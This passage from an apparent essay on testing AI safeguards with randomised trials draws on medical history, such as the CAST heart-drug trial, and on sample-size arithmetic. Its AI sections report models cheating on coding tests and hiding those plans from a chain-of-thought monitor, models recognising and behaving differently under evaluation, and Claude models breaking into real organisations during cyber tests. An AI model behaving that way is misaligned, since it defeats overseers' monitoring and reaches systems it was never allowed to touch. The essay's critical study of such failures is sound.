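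A trial that does need an unprotected group can have a *stopping rule*, written in advance, that ends it as soon as the safeguard clearly helps or clearly does harm. An independent committee can check the results so the safety team doesn't have to judge its own work. Stopping early limits how many people go without a working safeguard, but repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm, which means finding a difference when the safeguard does nothing. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five evenly spaced checks have about a 14% chance of at least one, so the committee needs a stricter standard at each check. Trials that stop early for success also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when luck has made the safeguard look good, and they can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

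A developer can also make an optional protection, such as parental controls, available to everyone and randomly invite only some people to use it. The trial then estimates the protection's effect only on people who use it because they were invited, and they may differ from those who would turn it on anyway or never would. If the invitation persuades only a few people, the trial will need very many users to detect any effect.

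Testing on simulated users avoids the problem, because nobody is in danger. But it can't show whether a real person would follow the model's advice, ignore it or move to another chatbot, and simulated users may behave more predictably than people in distress.

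## Why experts who are sure of a treatment do not test it

Random assignment is easiest to defend when experts admit that they don't know which option is better, but they often feel sure. Doctors who are certain that a treatment saves lives may find the suggestion of a trial insulting, because they see a trial as denying the treatment to half the patients to confirm what everybody already knows. A bad result seems impossible to them, so they aren't afraid of one.

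A doctor's confidence in a treatment usually starts with a good theory of how it works. The doctor then sees patients improve, though many would have improved without it. After the doctor has taught and written about the treatment for some years, their reputation depends on it, and anyone who questions the treatment seems to be questioning them too.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. But nobody knew whether treating the extra beats reduced the risk, as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) notes. Earlier studies were too small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club.

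Some doctors thought it unethical to give such patients a placebo. CAST's original statistical plan looked only for a benefit, which suggests how unlikely harm seemed. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a public record of the trial, reports that 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. The researchers first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomly assigned only those who responded to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. Every randomised patient had therefore already been treated successfully by the standard cardiologists were using.

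In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the researchers stopped that too because of excess deaths.

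The extra beats were a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about because it is quicker or easier to observe. The drugs reduced the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. A proxy can mislead this way if it is only a sign of the underlying problem, as extra beats may be of a damaged heart, or if the treatment has another effect that the proxy doesn't measure. In 1991, the CAST researchers still could not explain the deaths.

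Drug companies already had records on more than 3,000 patients, but *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that those records gave no indication of the danger. CAST revealed it with only 725 patients on the drugs, because it had a control group. At CAST's death rates, a cardiologist who treated 50 such patients would lose about four of them in ten months instead of about two. Heart attack survivors often die, so four deaths would not look strange, and the cardiologist could not tell which two the drug had caused. Fainting, heart failure and further nonfatal heart attacks gave no warning either, because they were about equally common in the drug and control groups.

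### An operation and its imitation

Angina is chest pain that occurs when too little blood reaches the heart muscle. In the 1950s some surgeons treated it by tying off the internal mammary arteries, which run down the inside of the chest wall. They expected the blocked blood to flow through small connecting vessels to the heart. The operation needed only a local anaesthetic, and surgeons reported that most of their patients felt better, some dramatically.

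With results like these, a controlled test seemed unnecessary. It would also be unpleasant, because a surgeon would have to cut open the chests of some sick people without treating them. Leonard Cobb and colleagues ran such a test in Seattle and published the results in 1959 as *An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic*. The surgeon exposed the arteries of 17 patients and only then learned, by random assignment, whether to tie them. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them afterwards knew who had received the real operation. The patients did not know that some of them would get a sham operation, and an ethics committee today would not allow researchers to withhold that.

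Over the next six months, five of the eight patients with tied arteries reported marked improvement, and so did five of the nine who had the sham operation. Use of nitroglycerin, a drug that relieves angina, fell by 34% after the real operation and by 42% after the sham. In 1960 Grey Dimond and colleagues reported a similar trial in Kansas with 18 patients. Most of the 13 who had the real operation improved, as did all five who had the sham.

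The two trials had only 35 patients in total, so they could not rule out a small benefit. But they showed that patients could improve just as much when the surgeon left their arteries alone, so the improvement surgeons had seen was not evidence for the theory. Surgeons soon gave up the operation.

### Chemotherapy at the highest dose

Doctors took much longer to test high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer. The theory was again attractive, because higher doses killed more cancer cells in the laboratory. Those doses also destroyed patients' bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so in the 1980s doctors began to collect some of a patient's marrow, give a dose that would otherwise have killed her, and then return the marrow. Tumours often shrank, and the women lived longer than earlier patients who had received ordinary chemotherapy.

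That comparison had a serious selection problem, because doctors offered transplants only to women who were young and healthy enough to survive them. In 1997 Rahman and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas looked back at 1,581 women with advanced breast cancer who had all received standard chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant survived for a median of 30 months, and the rest for 17. None of the women had received a transplant, so selection alone could produce a large difference in survival.

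The trials had trouble recruiting. Many women who believed a transplant was their best chance did not want to risk being assigned to the control group, and they could get a transplant outside a trial if their insurer paid. When insurers refused because the treatment was experimental, some patients sued. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to pay for Nelene Fox's transplant. Richard Rettig and colleagues estimate in their history of the treatment, *False Hope* (2007), that between 23,000 and 40,000 American women received it.

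Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues needed seven years to enrol 553 women whose cancer had spread. They randomised 199 of those who responded to initial chemotherapy, and reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000. After three years, 32% of the transplant group were alive, compared with 38% of those on conventional chemotherapy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. William Peters, one of the treatment's leading advocates, ran a trial of 785 women with earlier-stage disease. It found in 2005 that 71% of each group were alive after five years, and that the high-dose treatment had killed 33 women. The most encouraging trials had come from Werner Bezwoda in South Africa, but American auditors discovered in 2000 that he had misrepresented the research.

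This could happen without anyone being cynical. Doctors who offered the transplants were treating women who would probably die, many of whom begged for the treatment. But the belief that a trial was unnecessary delayed the trial, while each year's new patients made the treatment look more established.

### Archie Cochrane's two sets of results

The British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane found that experts who opposed a trial could also apply different standards of evidence to its results. Hospitals were opening coronary care units, which were wards for people who had just had a heart attack. Cochrane supported a trial in south-west England that randomly assigned patients to one of these units or to care at home. Many cardiologists thought the trial was unethical.

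In the memoir *One Man's Medicine* (1989), Cochrane describes presenting early results to a committee. Slightly fewer patients had died at home than in hospital, but the difference was far too small to mean anything. Cochrane first showed some of the cardiologists a version of the report with the numbers swapped, so that home care looked slightly worse. They told Cochrane "we always thought you were unethical" and demanded that the trial end immediately. When Cochrane apologised, showed them the real numbers, and asked them to demand just as firmly that the coronary care units close, they were silent.

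This anecdote comes from one of the people in it and involves only a few doctors, but the trial's final report in 1976 also suggests how strongly doctors felt. They had allowed random assignment for only 450 of nearly 1,900 patients. Of those 450, 12% of the home group and 14% of the hospital group died within four weeks, so neither place was clearly safer. Hospital care for heart attacks has since improved enormously, so the result does not show where a patient should go now.

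### How often plausible treatments fail

People are more likely to remember and retell cases in which confident experts were wrong than the many in which they were right, so a few famous failures can't show how often a trial would surprise them. Several researchers have tried to estimate how often trials do.

The sociologist Peter Rossi, who spent much of his career evaluating American social programs, proposed in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules* (1987) that the expected net impact of any large social program is zero. His "stainless steel law" was that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find no effect. Rossi was summarising long experience, somewhat exaggerated, and did not count results from a defined set of trials. Even if the average effect is zero, some programs may help and others do harm, and an evaluation with too few participants can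 miss a real but modest effect.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Kaplan and Irvin think much of this change happened because researchers began registering their trials publicly around 2000 and naming the main outcome in advance. Researchers who do this can't measure ten things and then feature the one that improved.

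But this is itself a before-and-after comparison. Heart care improved over those decades, so a new drug had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the easiest gains. The institute also had little reason to pay for a huge trial of a treatment that nobody doubted, so treatments in ordinary use could fail less often than the ones it tested.

Brown, de Barra and Earp (2022), in *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, cite a review of 363 papers that re-examined newer medical practices already in use. About 40% found the newer practice no better than the older one, and another 22% were inconclusive. Researchers may have chosen practices they already doubted, and the papers all came from one leading journal, which may prefer surprising results. Brown and colleagues also explain that a treatment with good science behind it can still fail because diseases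 have many interacting causes, animals differ from people, and early results are often exaggerated. One team tried to repeat 193 influential experiments in cancer biology but managed to repeat only 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the originals.

These failure rates don't transfer directly to anything else, but they matter for how much an expert should infer from an improved proxy. Suppose that 40 of 100 plausible treatments work, and that 36 of those 40 improve the proxy. So do 36 of the 60 that don't work, because their inventors chose them for that effect. A treatment that improves the proxy then has only a 50% chance of working. An expert who trusts the proxy might assume that only three of the 60 useless treatments improve it, and would put the chance at 92%. Both estimates are based on the same improvement, so somebody has to measure the final outcome to find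 out which is closer.

### When a safety score is the proxy

AI developers usually use the score on a safety test as the proxy, and that score can improve without any change in what happens to people or in how a model behaves in untested situations.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its plan to cheat in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and a second model flagged such plans. When the researchers penalised the flagged reasoning during training, the plans largely disappeared from the chain of thought, but much of the cheating continued. Anyone who tracked only the number of flags would have thought that the penalty worked. As in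 CAST, the intervention acted on the warning sign, and here it also made the warning sign less useful.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a related worry at Anthropic that more of a model's thinking may now take place without appearing in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If more thinking is now hidden, reassuring written reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a year ago, and a safeguard that relied on it could become less effective without any change in its score.

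Lindsey also writes that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a frank statement from people who investigate the failures at the company that sells the model. But like Rossi's law, it is a summary of experience, without a count of how often the training fails to carry over. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training at Anthropic do carry over to very different situations, so a developer can't assume either result in advance.

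OpenAI tested whether a language model behaves better if it reads about AI systems that behave well. The idea seems reasonable because models first learn from enormous amounts of text, including many stories about AI systems that behave badly. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the experiment, which gave some copies of a model documents about well-behaved AI and other copies documents about misaligned AI. The copies read these documents in *midtraining*, a stage between the initial training and the later training that turns the model into an assistant. The documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, with the model chatting or working as an agent, the choice of documents made little difference.

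The experiment covered only one model and one midtraining method, and OpenAI remains hopeful about others. But a team that had tested its model only in situations like those in the documents could easily have concluded that the choice of documents mattered a lot.

### How well safety researchers judge ideas

If experienced researchers could reliably tell which safety ideas would work, developers would need fewer experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal. Before discussing the proposals, two researchers agreed on which of a pair was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

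The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher now held with strong confidence, but was 42% for those held with medium confidence. To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher saw a clear gap in quality. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of those choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them, and most of the others did about as well as chance.

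Strong confidence was therefore somewhat informative, at least after a conversation with a colleague. In 17% of cases, the disagreement arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. The most common identified source, at 23%, was different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so *TASTE* can show whether researchers agree with each other but not whether they are right. Many cardiologists agreed about suppressing extra heartbeats, and they were wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time might have improved agreement, but researchers who disagree this much about which ideas are worth trying have little basis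 for calling a test of those ideas unnecessary.

Chen and colleagues tested human researchers' ideas in their study of AI agents as safety researchers, and those ideas performed worse than the agents' best methods. The human researchers had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The agents could keep adjusting their methods to improve the scores, so the comparison didn't test judgement alone. It does suggest that, when a score is available, trying many things works better than relying on an experienced person's first choice.

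### Are AI researchers less prone to this than doctors?

AI researchers should in some ways be less likely than doctors to skip testing a treatment because they are sure it works. A cardiologist in 1987 might never have taken part in a randomised trial, while an AI researcher can compare two versions of a model in an afternoon and regularly sees clever ideas fail. Frequent failure probably makes researchers less certain of their next idea, and less embarrassed if it fails too. They also don't have to face a patient who got the worse version.

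Some teams have publicly given up methods they had worked on for years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts. In March 2025 it reported that a much simpler method detected harmful requests better. By December it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it committed to measuring progress through empirical feedback. Doctors took far longer to give up high-dose chemotherapy, though they also had to wait years to learn who survived.

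Experimenting every day protects researchers only from mistakes that their experiments can reveal. Cardiologists who prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats also had quick, objective feedback. They could record a patient's heartbeat before and after a dose and see the extra beats disappear, and each new recording made them more confident in a treatment that was killing some of their patients. Similarly, an AI researcher who runs a hundred comparisons against the same safety test learns a lot about how to improve the score but almost nothing about whether a better score means less harm. The researcher may even become overconfident, because a hundred experiments feel like strong evidence.

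The risk is probably greatest for protections that seem obviously good. A refusal looks safer than an answer, and a crisis message looks kinder than none, so the people who add them may see no need to check what users do next. A refusal counts as a success in the developer's records even if the user then gets the answer from another chatbot.

No study has compared how doctors and AI researchers respond to the suggestion of a trial, so any comparison is partly a guess. AI researchers are probably less attached to particular methods than those doctors were, but there is little reason to think they are much better at doubting their own measures. A developer could check at little expense whether its staff's confidence is justified. Before each controlled test of a safeguard, the people who built it could write down the effect they expect and how sure they are, and someone else could keep the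 record. If those who said they were 90% sure were right nine times in ten, the company could reasonably trust them and save its more expensive trials for the doubtful cases.

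## Cost, speed and rare harms, and when a trial is the wrong tool

A developer that wants to know whether its safeguards work may still have good reasons not to run a trial. The trial might finish after the company has replaced the model, or need more users than the company has. Some safeguards have such obvious effects, or guard against such rare events, that other evidence is better. But a developer can also give these reasons for skipping a test that would be easy to run.

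### Eight weeks and four new models

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Over eight weeks participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques.

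Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the study's five tasks, so the models may have helped a little.

In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the organisers described what the trial required. It cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of writing a good set of biology test questions for AI models. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and finding staff was harder than finding money. The organiser sees the shortage of such staff, especially people who can manage daily operations, as the main barrier to running more trials. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it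 can't wait for a trial like this each time.

A quicker study may answer a different question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer. Those with AI models did much better than those with only the internet, and outperformed experts. Both results can be right, because solving a problem on a screen doesn't require keeping cells alive for three weeks.

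Speed is a weaker objection to testing safeguards, because a safeguard can outlast the model it protects. OpenAI could keep its safety summaries through several new versions of ChatGPT. Paskov and colleagues explain that if a model changes for everyone in a trial at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, though the measured effect then covers more than one version of the model. One of their interviewees, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that the model refused more requests after an update and could no longer get the earlier version. A developer can keep the old version of its own model, so this problem mostly affects outsiders.

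The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. This makes sense only if the developer can still act on a result that arrives after release, for instance by tightening the filters on a model that runs on its own servers. A developer that has made its model available for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

Cost also depends on the question. Active Site had to recruit strangers and equip a laboratory. A chatbot company that wants to test break reminders already has users, software to assign them at random, and a record of how long they stay.

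### Who pays when everyone learns

Before the Active Site trial's results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to the METR essay, the results surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Any developer or government could learn from the trial in the same way, even one that had not helped pay for it.

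This can leave useful trials without a sponsor. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and the result is worth $1 million to each of five developers. The result is worth $5 million in total, but a developer that paid for the trial alone would lose $1 million while each of its rivals gained $1 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. If they split the cost, each would pay $400,000 and have a net gain of $600,000. The METR essay suggests pooled funding, or trials run by government AI safety institutes. Paskov and colleagues similarly think public and philanthropic funders should support work that "no single organization has incentives to undertake".

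The problem is most serious for general questions, such as whether crisis messages lead people to get help, because the answer would be useful to every chatbot company. A company that tests a filter built for its own product keeps more of the benefit. A company could also keep a general finding secret, but then its rivals would have to repeat the work or do without it.

### Counting rare harms

A trial of a safeguard against a rare harm may need an enormous number of people. Let *p*₁ be the share of people who are harmed without the safeguard and *p*₂ the share who are harmed with it. The number needed in each group is approximately

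*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a safeguard that halves the harm, the formula gives these sizes:

| Harm without the safeguard | Harm with it | People needed in each group | Harms expected in the control group |
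|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 4,700 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 47 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 470 million | 47 |

The last column stays the same because the trial always needs about 47 harms in the control group, compared with about 24 in the group with the safeguard. If the harm is rarer, the trial needs more people to observe that many. The ethical problem is worse for grave harms, since the safeguard would have prevented about half of those 47. A trial can't be used when the harm is a pandemic, because waiting for even one would be unacceptable.

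The same arithmetic applies to test prompts. Kaur calculated the power of eight widely used sets of safety questions to detect a halving of harmful replies from 1 in 100. None reached 80%, and AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, reached 23%. Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If a set contains groups of *m* prompts written from the same template, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the developer needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many prompts. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 4,700 to about 16,000.

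A developer can often make a trial smaller by enrolling only users at higher risk of the harm. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users overall might affect 1 in 100 of those who have told the chatbot they are thinking about suicide. A trial of that group would need about 9,400 people in total instead of 940,000. Including everyone else would mostly add noise, because a safeguard such as the safety summary changes nothing for users who have shown no signs of danger.

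When nearly everyone already has the safeguard, the developer mainly has to worry about the size of the holdout. In the earlier example, the developer withheld a safeguard from 10,000 of the million people who discuss self-harm. If the safeguard cuts serious harm from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, that holdout is somewhat too small to reliably detect the difference, and the developer would need about 16,000 people in it.

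A trial can also be smaller if it counts a more common outcome, such as dangerous replies, though this count is only a proxy for harm to users.

Experts disagree about whether a trial that is too small is better than none. *Much ado about something*, which discusses a Danish trial of face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that an uninformative trial can increase uncertainty, partly because people trust randomised evidence so much. It concludes that running no trial is sometimes the best option. *Randomization in phase II trials* argues that small randomised trials of drugs can be informative and that a small sample does not justify leaving out the control group.

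Much of the danger comes from reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". The margin of error in the Active Site trial allowed for anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. By the formula above, a trial of that size would reliably detect an improvement only if AI raised completion from 6.6% to about 22%. Adding a third group with safety filters would have shown little about the filters, because the trial detected no benefit from AI for them to remove. A developer that runs a small trial should publish the range of effects its result leaves open, so nobody mistakes a weak test for proof that a safeguard is useless.

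### One training run is one observation

Testing a training method raises a different problem of sample size. Suppose a developer trains one model with a new safety method and another without it, then gives both the same 100,000 prompts. The first model gives fewer harmful replies, by far more than the choice of prompts could explain. But even two models trained by the same method can differ, because training involves random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. More prompts would measure the gap between these two models more precisely without showing whether the method caused it. To show that, the developer would need more training runs, because the method is assigned to whole runs and there is only one of each kind.

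A *permutation test* shows how little that proves. With *k* runs that use the new method and *k* that don't, there are C(2*k*, *k*) ways to choose which runs use it. If the method does nothing, each choice is equally likely to pick out the *k* safest models, so the chance that the new method produces all *k* of them by luck is 1/C(2*k*, *k*). That chance is 1 in 2 with one run of each kind, 1 in 6 with two, and 1 in 20 with three. The last is 0.05, which just reaches the usual standard for a significant result. If a run cost $50 million, the six runs needed to reach that standard would cost $300 million, even with a perfect result.

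The permutation test ignores the size of the gap, so a developer that knows how much its runs usually vary may need fewer runs. Suppose repeated runs of the same training method produce harmful-reply rates with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The difference between two such runs then has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If the new method cuts harmful replies from 30% to 5%, a single pair of runs is good evidence, because chance would rarely produce a gap of 25 points. If it cuts them by only four points, the developer needs about nine runs with each method.

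A developer can learn how much runs vary by training small models many times. It can also repeat only the last stage of a flagship model's training from the same saved copy, which costs much less than repeating the full run, though full runs may vary differently. If it is only deciding whether to release a particular model, it doesn't need more training runs, because the question is about that model rather than the method.

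### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which was which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

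A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of all six open models studied differed between tests and ordinary conversations. Yet in a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

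If two versions of a model recognise tests equally often, a comparison between them may still be useful. But safety training can make a model better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 20% of tasks. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, its measured misbehaviour falls from 16% to 4%. The developer would report a 75% reduction, although real users would see no change.

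The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports that a model's covert misbehaviour increased when its reasoning about being tested was removed. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. This is reassuring about recognition that models put into words, but less so about unspoken recognition, which Heidari and colleagues found to be only weakly related to what models write.

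Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it expects no consequences. A developer therefore can't assume that the error always makes its safeguard look more effective than it is. The developer could measure how often each version recognises the test and report that figure next to the safety score. It could also compare the versions in live use, where there is no artificial test to recognise, so test recognition is a reason to run more randomised trials with real users.

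### Effects too large to need a trial

Some treatments work so dramatically that nobody needs a control group. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a bead stuck high in one nostril. A nurse suggested closing the other nostril while the child's mother blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. This worked for 15 children in a series of 19. When a bead has been stuck for hours and comes out within seconds of the treatment, the treatment probably caused it.

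Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is very likely to be real if the treatment changes the rate of an outcome by more than a factor of ten and luck alone would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. Connecticut's traffic deaths fell by a factor of only 1.14. Effects are easiest to recognise when they appear quickly in a stable condition. But depression rises and falls by itself, so a person who feels better after a crisis message might have felt better anyway. Glasziou and colleagues add that even when a treatment obviously works, it may take a trial to show whether another works better.

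Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel likewise argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* (2023) that a control group adds nothing if the outcome without treatment is certain. Some AI safeguards come close to this. An AI agent without permission to send email can't forward private messages, whatever hidden instructions it reads. Engineers need to check that the block has no gaps, but they don't need to withhold it from a random half of customers.

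Safety training can also have large effects on what a model writes. In OpenAI's test on difficult mental-health conversations, replies that broke the company's rules became about nine times less common. This is strong evidence about the replies but not about users' distress.

People often overestimate how obvious an effect is. In 2003 a joke article in the BMJ noted that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, found 35 later articles that defended a particular medical practice by comparing it to a parachute. Researchers had begun or finished trials of 22 of the practices. The trials supported six, refuted five and gave mixed results for another five, and the rest had stopped early or produced no results yet. For the successful practices whose benefit Hayes and colleagues could calculate, doctors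 had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit, which is a much smaller effect than a parachute's.

### Learning from crashes

Aviation became much safer without randomized trials on passengers. When two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of many flights. The cabin eventually split, which showed that metal fatigue could destroy the plane. Engineers could then design stronger ones.

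A trial would have been impractical as well as cruel. If a fault brings down one flight in 10 million, a trial would need about 940 million flights to detect that a repair halves the risk. The world's airlines would take more than 20 years to fly that many. Investigators can learn more from one crash because they have wreckage and flight recordings, and planes of the same model share the same parts. Engineers can also load a wing until it breaks without putting passengers at risk.

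AI developers have begun to investigate incidents in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face's systems. Without using a control group, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Its search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic explained in its next system card that it had since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

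But an investigator's first explanation may be wrong. The test instructions had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic at first said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes how the company's later assessment contradicted that account. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It could test this explanation, much as the Comet investigators tested theirs, by replaying the incidents many times and varying the strength of that evidence.

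This approach suits safeguards that control what AI agents can access and monitors that watch what they do. Their failures are often distinct events that leave a log, and engineers can test a monitor separately by giving it known attacks and counting the ones it misses. The approach suits filters against deliberate misuse less well, because an attacker, unlike metal fatigue, can look for a new weakness after each repair. It suits protections for lonely or distressed users worst of all, because slow harms often produce no distinct event to investigate. Like treatments for depression, these protections have modest effects on a condition that also changes by itself, so they need randomised trials most.

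### Telling an obstacle from an excuse

A developer that faces a real obstacle to running a trial can usually quantify it by stating how common the harm is, the smallest improvement worth having, and how many users or training runs the trial would need. Outsiders can then check the arithmetic and suggest a cheaper design. *Randomization in phase II trials* notes that medical researchers who leave out a control group often give no detailed justification. A developer that says only that trials are impractical likewise gives outsiders little to check.

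A company that regularly spends six weeks comparing two subscription offers among a million users can't reasonably claim that a six-week trial of break reminders is too slow or expensive. It might reasonably make that claim about a trial of a biology filter.

Even a real obstacle rules out only some tests. A developer that can't measure whether its filter prevents pandemics can still repeat its red-teaming with the filter off. If six flagship training runs are too expensive, it can run sixty small ones. If it has done neither, cost and rarity don't fully explain the missing evidence.

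Finally, if a harm is too rare for a trial to show that a safeguard fails, a few months without incident can't show that the safeguard works either. A developer that cites rarity as a reason not to run a trial, and then advertises that nobody has been harmed, is applying that argument selectively.

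## How medicine came to require trials

Doctors once had most of the reasons to avoid controlled trials that AI developers have now, and drug companies also had a lot of money at stake. Yet American law now generally bars a company from selling a new drug until it has tested the drug against a control group. That change began with a shortage and took several decades.

### A drug too scarce to give to everyone

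In the 1940s tuberculosis killed about 25,000 people a year in Britain, and penicillin did not work against it. A new American antibiotic, streptomycin, worked well in guinea pigs. Britain had few dollars after the war, so the government bought only 50 kilograms for the Medical Research Council (MRC) to test.

The Medical Research Council (MRC) gave some of its streptomycin to patients with two forms of tuberculosis that had almost always been fatal. It used no control group because any recovery was good evidence that the drug worked. But patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered on their own, even from advanced disease, so the MRC planned a randomised trial for them. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004) describes the trial from the viewpoint of a doctor who coordinated it at one London hospital. The 107 patients were aged 15 to 30, had severe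 disease in both lungs, and were not told they were in a trial. All of them got bed rest, the standard treatment, and 55, chosen at random, also got streptomycin.

After six months, four of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. The groups' results were closer over the next six months, with eight more deaths on streptomycin and nine more in the control group. In many patients the bacteria had become resistant to the drug. Doctors soon learned that adding a second drug made resistance less common.

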